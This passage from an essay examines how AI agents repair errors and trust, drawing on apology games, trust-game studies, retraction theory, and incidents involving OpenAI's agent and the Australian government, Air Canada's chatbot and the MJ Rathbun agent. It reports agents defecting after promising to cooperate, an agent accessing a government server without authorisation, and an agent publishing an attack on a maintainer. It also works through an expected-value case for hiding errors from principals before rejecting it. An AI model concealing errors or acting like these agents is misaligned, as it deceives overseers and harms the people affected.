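| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 games | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 games | 1 of 30 |

After apologising, Mistral exploited its partner again about half the time. When both players had defected in the previous round, Mistral cooperated in 49% of the games in which it apologised and 94% of those in which it didn't, so a partner had more reason to expect cooperation when Mistral didn't apologise. It also routinely apologised after its partner had exploited it, when it had nothing to apologise for. In the 30 games of this kind where the players knew nothing about earlier rounds, both players always apologised and then always defected.

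Claude's apologies were better evidence that it would cooperate. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated in 73% of the games in which it apologised and 41% of those in which it didn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were even more reliable, but they apologised almost every time they defected. A partner could therefore learn nothing from their apologies that it couldn't learn from their general record, as the signalling theory predicts for an apology that everyone gives.

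The players' stated reasons for apologising were no better a guide to whether cooperation would follow. When players that had exploited their partners said they were apologising to repair trust, both sides went on to cooperate in about 74% of Claude's games but only 23% of Mistral's. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated. Ufeoshi and colleagues caution against reading this as deceit. In another game, Claude described defection as cooperation, so some of the broken promises may have come from confusing the two options.

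Compensation was not a reliable sign that a partner could believe the apology. Claude and its partner both cooperated in 3 of the 14 games in which Claude paid, but in 9 of the 16 in which it apologised without paying. It is doubtful that the payment was costly in the sense signalling theory requires, because it was a number in a prompt and the game ended after the next choice. The models also chose when to apologise and pay, so the effect of either can't be determined from these figures.

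Gemini's results separate the apology from the response to it unusually clearly, because the same model played both parts. As the offender, it apologised and then cooperated 99% of the time, but as the injured partner it cooperated only 46% of the time, even after reading the apology. If each copy had known how reliably the other would keep its word, and many rounds remained, cooperation would have made more sense. But the injured copy had only the apology and the record of having just lost 10 points.

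## Hidden errors and silent repair

People can accept or reject an apology only for something they know about, and an agent that quickly reverses its own errors may never have to offer one. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of invoices by mistake while reorganising a company's shared drive. It notices, restores the folder from a backup within a minute and confirms that every file matches the original. Nobody has opened the folder in the meantime. Should the agent tell its principal?

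Silent repair means reversing an error without telling the people it concerned. As in the earlier case of the file deleted and restored at night, it leaves no social effects to undo, whereas reporting the error would create some.

### The case for saying nothing

The case for silence has three premises:

1. The principal has lost nothing.
2. Nobody's beliefs or plans have changed.
3. Reading a report takes attention that the principal could spend on something else.

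If all three are true, a report costs attention and probably some trust, and the principal seems to get nothing in return.

The first premise relies on the agent's own check, and agents can be wrong about what they have restored, as the Replit agent was wrong about whether recovery was possible. The restored files may match the originals even though the folder's sharing permissions have reset. A payment program may have needed the invoices during the minute they were missing. The principal may know about such dependencies when the agent doesn't. Restoring the folder also doesn't fix the cause of the error, and the next folder affected may have no backup.

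The second premise is true, but the principal's beliefs should have changed, because the error is evidence about the agent's skill. Silent repair preserves the trust people had before the error, including any trust the agent doesn't deserve. A principal who never hears of the error may then let the agent work on files that nobody has backed up.

The third premise is the strongest. A principal who gets a message about every small slip will soon stop reading them. Brown and Patterson's e-mail server also didn't notify users when a repair changed messages they had never seen. But the administrator responsible for the server had started the repair and knew all about it. One line in a daily summary takes a few seconds to read, so the principal's limited attention is a reason to keep the report short rather than to leave it out.

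The daily summary also makes it hard for the agent to hide an error by silence alone, because agents usually describe their work when they finish a task. If the agent writes that it reorganised the drive without any problems, it has made a false statement.

### Recovery with and without lies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) measured how much a false statement adds to the damage. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game with what they thought was the same partner. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. (They could also take $3 and leave the partner $3, but rarely did.) If they passed the $6, it tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

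The researchers fixed the partner's decisions in advance. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9, an equal split, in every round after that. Participants learned what the partner had decided to return even in rounds when they kept their money, so everyone saw the same conduct.

Half of the participants also received a false message before each of the first two rounds. The first read, "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." In the second, the partner promised to "really" return $12 this time. The other half received no message before those rounds. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both or neither.

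The lies worked at first. Among participants who got no promise or apology, those who had received the false messages were 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money in the second round. In the third round, after two losses, the two groups passed equally often. Then the partner began returning $9, and participants who had not been lied to regained trust much faster. By the sixth round, they were 36 points more likely to pass.

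Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to these decisions to estimate where trust would level off. Their estimates of long-term earnings imply the following rates of passing.

| Message before the third round | No earlier lies | After two lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 86% | 73% |

The partner took the same money in both columns and behaved equally well afterwards. Without lies, a promise raised passing in the third round by 58 points, but it lost nearly all of that effect after lies. Even without lies, the promise made no difference in the long run, since participants could by then judge the partner by the partner's actions. The study was too small to show that the differences between messages in the right-hand column, though they look large, were more than chance.

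The apology had no reliable effect on recovery, whether or not there had been lies. It expressed regret and accepted blame, but it didn't explain anything, offer repayment or mention the future. In Kim and colleagues' films, the applicant's apology included a promise that the offence wouldn't happen again, so the promise may have produced some of the benefit they attributed to apologising.

Lying also paid off only in the short term. The false messages earned the partner about $9 extra over the first two rounds. Over the next four, the partner earned about $7.50 less than one who had not lied, with an estimated loss of more than $3 in each later round. At that rate, the gain would have been gone by the seventh round.

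Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". Their evidence for "never" is weak, because participants saw only a few rounds of good conduct and the long-term figures are extrapolations. The 37-point gap in the top row has a standard error of 17 points. The gap in the sixth round is much better established.

The results of this game suggest that, once the principal finds out about the invoices, an agent that failed to mention them will be easier to trust again than one that reported a problem-free day. However, participants always knew what the partner had taken, even when the partner had lied, so the results don't show what happens when someone discovers a hidden error.

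### Lies that help the other person

An agent might keep quiet about a problem it has already solved to save the principal from worrying. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, found that people can trust someone more for telling a well-meant lie. They argued that earlier experiments, including Schweitzer's own, had studied selfish lies, and so could not show whether people objected to the deception or the selfishness.

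In the first experiment, 125 adults recruited online each had a partner who saw the result of a coin toss and reported it to them. The participant then chose heads or tails without knowing how the choice would affect the payments. A correct choice paid the partner $2 and the participant nothing, while a wrong choice paid the partner $1.75 and the participant $1. By lying, the partner gave up 25 cents so that the participant could receive $1.

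In a later trust game, participants trusted partners who had told this lie more than partners who had told the truth and kept the $2. So did people who had only watched the lie and gained nothing from it. Lies that benefited both sides also raised trust. When Levine and Schweitzer varied honesty and intentions separately, intentions strongly affected whether participants passed their money, but honesty had no effect.

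But that game measures whether people expect a partner to treat them kindly. For their final experiment, Levine and Schweitzer designed a game to measure whether people would rely on what someone told them, and in that game well-meant lies reduced trust.

The second kind of trust matters more for an agent that works unsupervised. The owner of the invoices mainly needs to know whether to believe the agent's reports or check the drive. An agent that hides bad news out of consideration has to be checked just as often as one that hides it for worse reasons. The principal may also doubt that the agent was being considerate, since its silence spared them a few seconds of reading and may have kept it from losing its permissions.

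### Refusing to comment

If a bookkeeper notices that every invoice has the same modification date and asks what happened, the agent or its operator could admit the deletion, deny it or decline to answer. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested the last option in *Silence Speaks Volumes*. They call it reticence and define it as a statement that the accused can't or won't say whether an allegation is true.

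Their first study, with 102 American graduate students, used the story of the accountant and the incorrect tax return. In the new version, the applicant says the matter is complicated and should stay confidential between her and her old firm.

The second study gave 241 undergraduates in Singapore a different story. A chief executive asks his employees to take a 10% pay cut and promises to give up company stock worth about a tenth of his own pay. They agree, partly because of his promise. A month later, a newspaper reports that he received the stock anyway, because his contract doesn't allow the company to take it away. In one version he knew this when he made the promise, and in the other he didn't. He then apologises, denies receiving the stock, or says he can't comment for legal reasons.

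Average ratings of integrity, from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Who was accused, and of what | Apology | Denial | Refusal to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, ignorance | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Chief executive, ignorance | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| Accountant, deceit | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Chief executive, deceit | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

Ferrin and colleagues explain why refusing to comment does badly by drawing on an old disagreement about belief. Descartes thought that people understand a claim before they decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that they believe it as soon as they understand it, and reject it afterwards only if they have a reason to and make the effort. Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert favour Spinoza. If Spinoza was right, people who hear an accusation already believe it by the time the accused declines to comment. The refusal gives them no reason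 to stop, whereas a denial claims innocence and an apology suggests that the accused will do better.

The results support this account better for incompetence than for deceit. An accountant accused of deceit seemed more honest if she refused to comment than if she apologised. Participants were also as willing to rely on a deceitful chief executive who refused to comment as on one who denied everything (2.82 and 2.83 out of 7). In the second study, the median participant rated refusing to comment slightly above the middle of a legitimacy scale, yet the chief executive still got little credit for it.

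An accidental deletion is usually a failure of skill, the kind of failure for which refusing to comment compared worst with an apology. A denial is also risky if a log can disprove it, as the board's finding disproved the denial in Kim and colleagues' second study. So once the bookkeeper has asked, the operator should probably admit the deletion. These experiments don't cover the period before anyone asks, when silence carries no penalty and may never carry one.

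### The odds of being found out

Whether silence protects trust depends on how likely discovery is. Let C be the trust an agent loses by reporting an error, L the trust it loses if someone discovers that it hid the error, and d the probability of discovery. Reporting costs C for certain. Silence costs L with probability d and otherwise nothing, so its expected cost is d × L. Silence therefore does less damage only when

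d < C/L.

If reporting an error lowers trust by 1 unit and being caught concealing it lowers trust by 5, the agent loses less trust on average by keeping quiet when the chance of discovery is below 20%.

Nobody has measured C and L for agents, but the earlier calculation of how many good acts restore trust gives a rough ratio. Making up for an error took 4 good acts and making up for a lie took 15, which puts the threshold at about 27%. If the user watched the agent closely after the lie, making up for it took 296, which puts the threshold below 1.5%.

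Suppose an agent makes 50 errors over a year and hides them all, and each has an independent 2% chance of discovery. The chance that somebody discovers at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Silence still looks like the better choice for each error considered alone, because 2% is far below 20%.

This figure alone isn't enough to decide whether to hide or report the errors. If each discovery causes a loss of 5 units and has no further consequences, hiding all 50 errors has an expected loss of 50 × 0.02 × 5 = 5 units, compared with 50 units for reporting them all.

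A principal who finds one hidden deletion will probably search the logs for more. If that search reveals every hidden error, each one's chance of being discovered rises from 2% to 64%, and the expected loss from silence rises to about 159 units. With these numbers, silence becomes the worse policy at the twelfth hidden error, when the chance of at least one discovery passes 20%.

The assumption of independence also matters. If only an audit can reveal the errors, and the audit has a 2% chance of taking place, all 50 will come out together or not at all. The chance of being found out then stays at 2%, and silence remains the better policy on this measure. But most agents work where an error can surface in many ways, such as through a colleague, a backup report or an odd date on a file. If a company's agent has hidden one error from each of 200 customers, and each error has an independent 2%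 chance of discovery, there is a 98% chance that at least one customer will find out.

Reporting may also do less harm than the calculation assumes. Participants who chatted with Drew, the chatbot that gave false health advice, rated it higher when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it. The principal learns from a prompt report of the deleted invoices that the agent can make a bad mistake, but also that it can detect one and will admit it. If the second fact outweighs the first, C is negative, and staying silent can't be the better choice, however unlikely discovery is.

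### The principal's right to know

Some people would object to this whole calculation because they think the principal has a right to know, whatever the expected loss of trust. The folder belongs to the principal, and the agent works there only with the principal's permission. The principal can't properly decide whether to continue that permission if the agent withholds the evidence. If a house-sitter loses the keys for an hour and then finds them, the owner has suffered no harm but may still want to know so they can change the locks.

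The calculation favours silence most strongly when d is so small that nobody would ever find out, so an agent that followed it would also have a reason to delete the log entry. Most people would think deleting the entry makes the concealment worse. The calculation is wrong to count every loss of trust as a harm. The principal should trust the agent less if an accurate report shows that it is less reliable than they had thought.

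A right to know about every error would be unbearable in practice if people couldn't waive it, because nobody wants a message each time an agent mistypes a file name and corrects it. But a principal can give up part of that right in advance, for example by telling the agent to report only errors that affected more than ten files or lasted more than five minutes. Silence about smaller errors is then the principal's own choice, which the agent can't make for them. The principal can set these limits by weighing the drawbacks of reporting against those of silence, while the agent records every error in a log that it can't edit.

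If the principal has given no instructions, the agent should report the deletion. If the report turns out to be unnecessary, it wastes a few seconds and the principal can ask for fewer, but a failure to report is much harder to correct because the principal doesn't know about it. For the invoices, two sentences in the daily summary would be enough to give the times of the deletion and restoration and name any program that might have used the folder in between.

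### OpenAI's notice to the Australian government

A report can also come too late, or in the wrong form. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental agent that it did not intend to release. One of the agent's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to the transcript of the Australian prime minister's *Press conference* (2026), the agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June to a statistics site run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

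OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days later. The delay had two parts, based on the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the access for up to 55 days, because it found it only when it reviewed old training and test runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company then waited another 29 days.

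According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early notice can be wrong, and correcting it may reduce trust further. But waiting didn't prevent the need for a correction. The September e-mail said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Less than three weeks later, in a statement reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. A short notice in August, marked as preliminary, would have allowed for that correction.

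The form of the notice also caused trouble. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for security reports from the public, and Information Age reports that staff first saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily check. The e-mail had five paragraphs and ended with "Best". TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* is a fair example of the press reaction. In the e-mail, OpenAI also offered to brief the agency's security staff and provide evidence, but a government that learns of an intrusion this way may reasonably wonder whether the company understands how serious it is.

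Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, after a telephone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mcguirk (2026) reported in *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach* that Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable manner. He also said that people "have a right to know" what had happened, even though there was no evidence that it had affected any individual. The government itself had taken two weeks to tell the public after receiving the e-mail. When a journalist asked about the timing, Albanese said the government had been establishing the facts, an explanation similar to the one OpenAI later gave.

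OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it said that its models had accessed government sites without authorisation and that it "should have handled our response better". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had mishandled the incident.

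OpenAI disclosed the intrusion late but did not conceal it. The company volunteered the information, apparently before anyone in the Australian government had noticed. Albanese objected to the access itself, and he would probably have set up a taskforce and sought advice on possible offences even if OpenAI had called him in August. But the delay and the e-mail gave him two further complaints, both about decisions people at OpenAI made after they knew what the agent had done.

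## Statements and information that have reached other people

Deleting every copy of a message an agent has sent to other people usually doesn't undo its effects, because recipients can go on believing it or holding the sender to it. For example, OpenAI mistakenly told Services Australia by e-mail that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Deleting the e-mail could not have corrected the mistake, because the agency's staff had already read it and needed to be told it was wrong.

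### Annulment, retraction and amendment

Philosophers of language call promises, orders, invitations and assertions speech acts, because people do something by saying them. A promise gives the hearer a right to complain if the speaker breaks it. An order from someone with authority creates a duty, and an assertion commits the speaker to having reasons for it. In *Actually, Scratch That!*, Caponetto separates these changes in what people owe each other from the other effects of speaking, such as relief or anger. To undo changes of the first kind, a speaker can annul, retract or amend the speech act.

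Annulment declares that an act which seemed valid never was, as when a couple discover that a fake priest conducted their wedding. Suppose an agent accepts a supplier's offer of 500 chairs, although its operator had only allowed it to ask for prices. The operator can tell the supplier that the acceptance was void from the start. (A court may not agree if the supplier had good reason to think the agent could place orders.)

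Retraction ends the effects of a valid act. If a recruiting agent invites a candidate to an interview and the company then freezes hiring, the agent can withdraw the invitation. The candidate no longer has a right to the interview, but she did have one until the withdrawal. Caponetto therefore calls retraction retrospective but not retroactive.

Amending a statement leaves it in place but changes its content or strength. An agent that promised delivery by Friday may change the day to Monday, or it may say that Friday was only an estimate, which leaves the customer with a prediction instead of a promise.

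Some speech acts are easier to retract than others. Someone with authority can usually cancel an order without explanation, but Caponetto thinks someone taking back a promise must arguably give reasons. Some retractions also need the other side's consent, as when two companies end a contract by agreement. A speaker can retract an order only before people have carried it out. If an agent tells warehouse staff to repack 300 boxes and cancels the instruction after they have done 280, the cancellation spares them only the last 20.

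In *The Ethics of Retraction*, Kukla objects to Caponetto's earlier claim that a successful retraction restores the obligations people had before. A guest whose invitation has been withdrawn is not in the same position as someone who was never invited, and a couple who break off an engagement are not back where they were before the proposal. Caponetto's later account still holds that retraction resets the obligations the original act created, but says it does not undo the act's emotional and practical consequences. The disagreement matters little to an agent's operator. On either view, if the agent invites a candidate to an interview and then withdraws the invitation, a candidate who turned down another interview to attend is worse off than if the agent had never written to her.

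### Why deleting the text does none of these

Annulling, retracting and amending all require telling someone. Caponetto argues that a retraction fails unless the relevant audience, usually the people who received the original message, recognise it as a retraction. For example, you can't take back a promise to collect a friend from the airport by announcing to an empty room that you won't go.

If an operator deletes an agent's e-mail from the server without telling anyone, the recipient may already have acted on it or be planning to. A 

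candidate who has read an invitation to interview at ten on Tuesday still expects the interview and will probably turn up. If she looks for the e-mail and can't find it, she may guess that the company has changed its mind or that she filed it in the wrong folder. Deletion may also remove her proof of what the agent wrote, which is a separate harm.

Silently deleting a message is more like denying it than retracting it. Caponetto points out that speakers can only retract their own speech acts, so retracting something means admitting to having said it. People who deny having said it are trying to avoid that admission. An operator who deletes an agent's promise and later tells the customer there is no record of one has denied it, perhaps without meaning to. This becomes awkward if the customer kept a screenshot, which can disprove the denial just as logs can.

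Speakers can only retract their own acts, but an organisation can be the speaker even when different people speak for it. In 2018 Amnesty International withdrew an award it had given Aung San Suu Kyi in 2009, in a letter from a secretary general who had not held the post in 2009. Caponetto treats Amnesty as the speaker on both occasions. By the same reasoning, a company can retract what an agent said on its behalf, and a person can write the retraction. The company loses this option if it insists that the agent was speaking only for itself.

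### The customer who relied on a chatbot

Air Canada came close to taking that position in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an agent in the full sense, but its answer had the effects of a promise.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. It replied that anyone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong. According to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98, flew the next day, and bought a return ticket on 16 November for $845.38.

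Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November and spent months writing to the airline. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. An update would protect later customers, but Moffatt had already paid.

| When the airline might have corrected the statement | What Moffatt had done | What the correction could still have changed |
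|---|---|---|
| 11 November, before the first booking | Read the answer | Whether to fly, and when to ask for the lower fare |
| 14 November | Flown to Toronto | How to book and pay for the journey home |
| After 18 November | Taken both flights | Only who paid the difference |

Software has no record of these stages unless someone links the conversation to the bookings. The chatbot's text stayed the same throughout and would have been as easy to edit in December as on 11 November. Each purchase made a retraction less useful, until compensation was the only remedy left.

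Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It also accepted that Moffatt, the customer, would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare.

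The tribunal said damages should put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation. That position, written earlier as X*, was hard to estimate because, without the false answer, Moffatt might have stayed at home or might have asked for the reduced fare before leaving. The tribunal used the difference between the full and reduced fares, which fits the second possibility. It awarded $650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02, but this could not restore the choice of whether to make the trip. (The tribunal's figures for the two tickets add up to $10 more than the total it used, so Moffatt seems to have been slightly underpaid.)

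Kukla describes a tension behind cases like this: speakers need to be able to take statements back to correct mistakes, but nobody could rely on a commitment if speakers could take back anything without consequence. Companies want customers to act on their agents' answers, but a careful customer should ignore those answers if the company reserves the right to withdraw any of them after the customer has acted.

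### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In Moffatt, a court had a purchase price to work with. An accusation harms its target by changing what other people think of them, and those people may never hear from whoever tries to correct it.

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and decide which proposed changes to accept. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up some of the code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) and three further posts under the same title give the fullest account.

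Shambaugh closed the request. The project required every contribution to involve a person who understood the code, and he had written up the task as an easy first contribution for new programmers. The agent then searched his contribution history and published a post of about 1,100 words that named him in the title. The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and speculated that he felt threatened because an AI could do his job. The agent also linked to the post in the public discussion of the rejected code.

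*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own log of the episode, lists the steps of a "counterattack", the last of which is "Made it a permanent public record". In the log, the agent also describes deleting its first comment, which contained a broken link, and posting another with a working link. The replacement helped more people reach the accusation.

After Shambaugh published his reply, the agent apologised for its behaviour, both in the discussion and in a new post. But Shambaugh notes that the agent left the attack online when it posted the apology. Caponetto holds that people who retract something must then act consistently with the retraction, and leaving an accusation online is hardly consistent with withdrawing it. Someone who followed a link straight to the attack might also never see the apology.

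On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the episode with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that false content "can become part of a persistent public record". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Ars took the article down that day, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to two days later, when the editor published an apology. The reporter, Benj Edwards, who later lost his job, said he had been working with a fever. When an AI tool refused to extract quotations, he pasted Shambaugh's text into ChatGPT to find out why, and mistook a paraphrase for the original.

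Some readers mistakenly took the withdrawal to mean that the story of the agent was false, so Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. He still considered the site's response a good example of how reputations should work, because readers knew whom to blame and the editor and the reporter both had reputations to lose.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days after the attack and described the project as a social experiment. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted a public record of what had happened, including the agent's side. *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* later reported that somebody had removed the attack but its content was still available elsewhere.

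Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his reply or the full discussion. The estimate is his own impression of comments about himself, and some commenters may have sided with the agent because they disagreed with the project's policy. He also thought he had been unusually well prepared, because he understood such agents, had little private information online and could spend hours writing a reply on the day of the attack.

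### How far the agent acted alone

There is good evidence that software was doing the posting. With help from a reader, Shambaugh compiled the account's public activity and found that it ran for 59 hours without a break, with the attack appearing about 8 hours in. The posts were long, came quickly and had many features typical of machine-written text.

Someone may have told the agent to attack him. A single instruction from its operator, with no further involvement, would have left much the same record. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their only response to the agent's reports of criticism was to tell it to "act more professional". Nobody has verified this account. The operator also published the agent's "soul document", a file of plain-English instructions about its personality. The file described the agent as a programming "God" and included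 instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but it didn't mention attacking anyone.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. 404 Media judged soon after the events that there was no way to know. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a well-known blog about AI, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but added that it would be trivial to prompt one to do it. Who was responsible affects how much blame the operator deserves, but it mattered less for Shambaugh's reputation because readers of the attack saw the same words in every case.

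### Why corrected falsehoods keep their influence

People could accept Shambaugh's reply that the accusation was unfair and still think less of him than if they had never seen the accusation. Psychologists call this general pattern the continued influence effect. People understand and remember a correction but keep using the false information when they reason.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the classic experiments in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet near where the fire began, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions such as what might have caused the explosions. Most who had read the correction could recall it, but many still used the paint and gas to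 explain the fire. It made little difference whether the correction came straight after the false report or several reports later.

Corrections worked better when they supplied another cause. Participants relied much less on the paint and gas when the reports also gave evidence of arson. This suggests that people hold on to a false claim partly because removing it leaves the event unexplained. A reader who learns only that Shambaugh was not acting out of insecurity still doesn't know why he rejected faster code. He gave one reason when he explained that the task was meant to teach beginners, and another when he later reported that the maintainers had decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

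Researchers disagree about how much misinformation continues to influence people after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Corrections did not completely remove the influence of misinformation, but the average remaining influence was a correlation of only 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, barely distinguishable from zero. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and put the remaining influence between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, a large effect. The two analyses drew on different sets of studies, so the safest reading is that corrections usually help a great deal, but the amount of false belief that remains varies widely.

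Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's view of the world, or came from the source of the original error. Corrections were less effective when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when time had passed. An agent that has misinformed someone should therefore usually send the correction itself, promptly and with the true explanation, or its operator should do so through the same account.

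A false accusation may be harder to correct than a false report about a fire, because an opinion of someone can outlast the belief that produced it. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson had people read negative claims about fictional politicians, followed immediately by corrections. They accepted that the claims were false, but still rated the politicians lower than people who had never read the claims did. Asking them only whether they believed the claims would have missed this effect.

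### Recalled messages and disclosed secrets

Mail and chat programs offer several ways to take a message back, which differ mainly in whether anyone could have read it first. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, so a cancelled message never reaches the recipient. Brown and Patterson put a similar delay before a final failure notice.

A true recall acts after a message has been delivered. The traditional recall function in Microsoft's Outlook works only on unread messages within the same organisation. If it fails, the recipient may have both the original message and a notice that the sender wanted it back, which makes them more likely to read the message. WhatsApp can remove a message from everyone's phone, but it leaves a notice that the message was deleted.

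Such a notice stops a sender from secretly rewriting a conversation, but readers have to guess why the message was deleted. The notice is the same whether the sender made a spelling mistake, chose the wrong chat or said something cruel. A colleague who sees that an agent has deleted a message about her appraisal is unlikely to assume that the agent was only correcting a spelling mistake. The agent's operator can tell readers what to disregard and why in one sentence, such as "the agent posted another team's figures here by mistake".

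Telling people to disregard something only partly works, however. Judges tell jurors to do this when they rule evidence inadmissible after the jury has heard it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. The inadmissible evidence influenced verdicts, and a judge's instruction to ignore it did not necessarily remove that influence, though explaining the ruling seemed to help.

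The jurors had a duty to disregard what they had heard, but the recipient of a leaked salary list has no such duty and may have a strong interest in using it. A confidentiality agreement can restrict what they say or do, and a court can punish them for breaking it, but neither can stop a manager from remembering a rival firm's salaries at the next pay review.

Some leaked secrets can be made useless. If an agent posts a password in a group chat, the owner can change it within a minute, and the posted one stops working. Access keys and bank cards can be replaced in the same way, but a medical history can't. A rule that classes both kinds of leak as "disclosure of confidential data" would leave out the most important difference between them.

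### What everyone knows that everyone knows

A disclosure also changes what people know about what others know. Suppose an agent sends ten employees separate e-mails saying that their department will close. All ten know, but none can tell whether the others do. Anyone who mentions it might be breaking the news, so they may all keep quiet. If the agent instead posts the same message in the department's group chat, where everyone can see who has read it, each employee knows that the others know, and that the others know that they know. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge.

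Common knowledge makes it easier to act together. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) had participants choose between working alone for a safe payment and working with a partner for a larger one that they would earn only if the partner made the same choice. People were more willing to take the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the opportunity to both partners than when each had learned of it privately. By the same logic, the employees who read the group chat are more likely to confront their manager that afternoon than the ten who read separate e-mails, although they know no more about the closure.

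Posting an embarrassing fact can be hard to undo even when everyone involved already knew it. Two colleagues may each know that one of them earns more, and get along well as long as neither has to acknowledge it. Once an agent has posted both salaries in front of them, they can't go back to pretending. Deleting the post removes the figures from the screen, but each colleague still knows that the other saw them. People who join the chat later may also learn from the deletion notice that it contained something they were not supposed to see.

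Public corrections can also help through the same mechanism. If an agent wrongly accuses an employee of theft in a meeting summary, its operator could write privately to everyone who received it. Each recipient would then know that the accusation was false, but the employee would still have to wonder who had read the correction. A correction in the next summary lets her assume that her colleagues know, and lets them treat her normally without worrying that somebody else still suspects her. But if hardly anyone saw the accusation, a public correction would tell more people about it.

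### The thank-you that Rob Pike did not want

On 25 December 2025, an AI agent e-mailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his contributions to computing. Pike reacted furiously in public, though the message accused him of nothing.

Willison traced the e-mail to AI Village, a project run by a small nonprofit called Sage. It gives several agents computers, a group chat and a goal, and lets the public watch. The goal was to raise money for charity when the project started in April, and on Christmas Day it was "Do random acts of kindness." The agents had e-mail accounts, and writing to admired programmers was an obvious way to be kind without spending money. Willison objected that thank-you notes from AI systems can't feel meaningful, which resembles the complaint that an agent gives up nothing by apologising.

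According to Gizmodo, Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, accepted that Pike had had "a strong negative experience". Binksmith said the team had updated the agents' instructions to tell them not to send unsolicited e-mail. This protected other people from similar messages, but nobody could do much about the one Pike had read.

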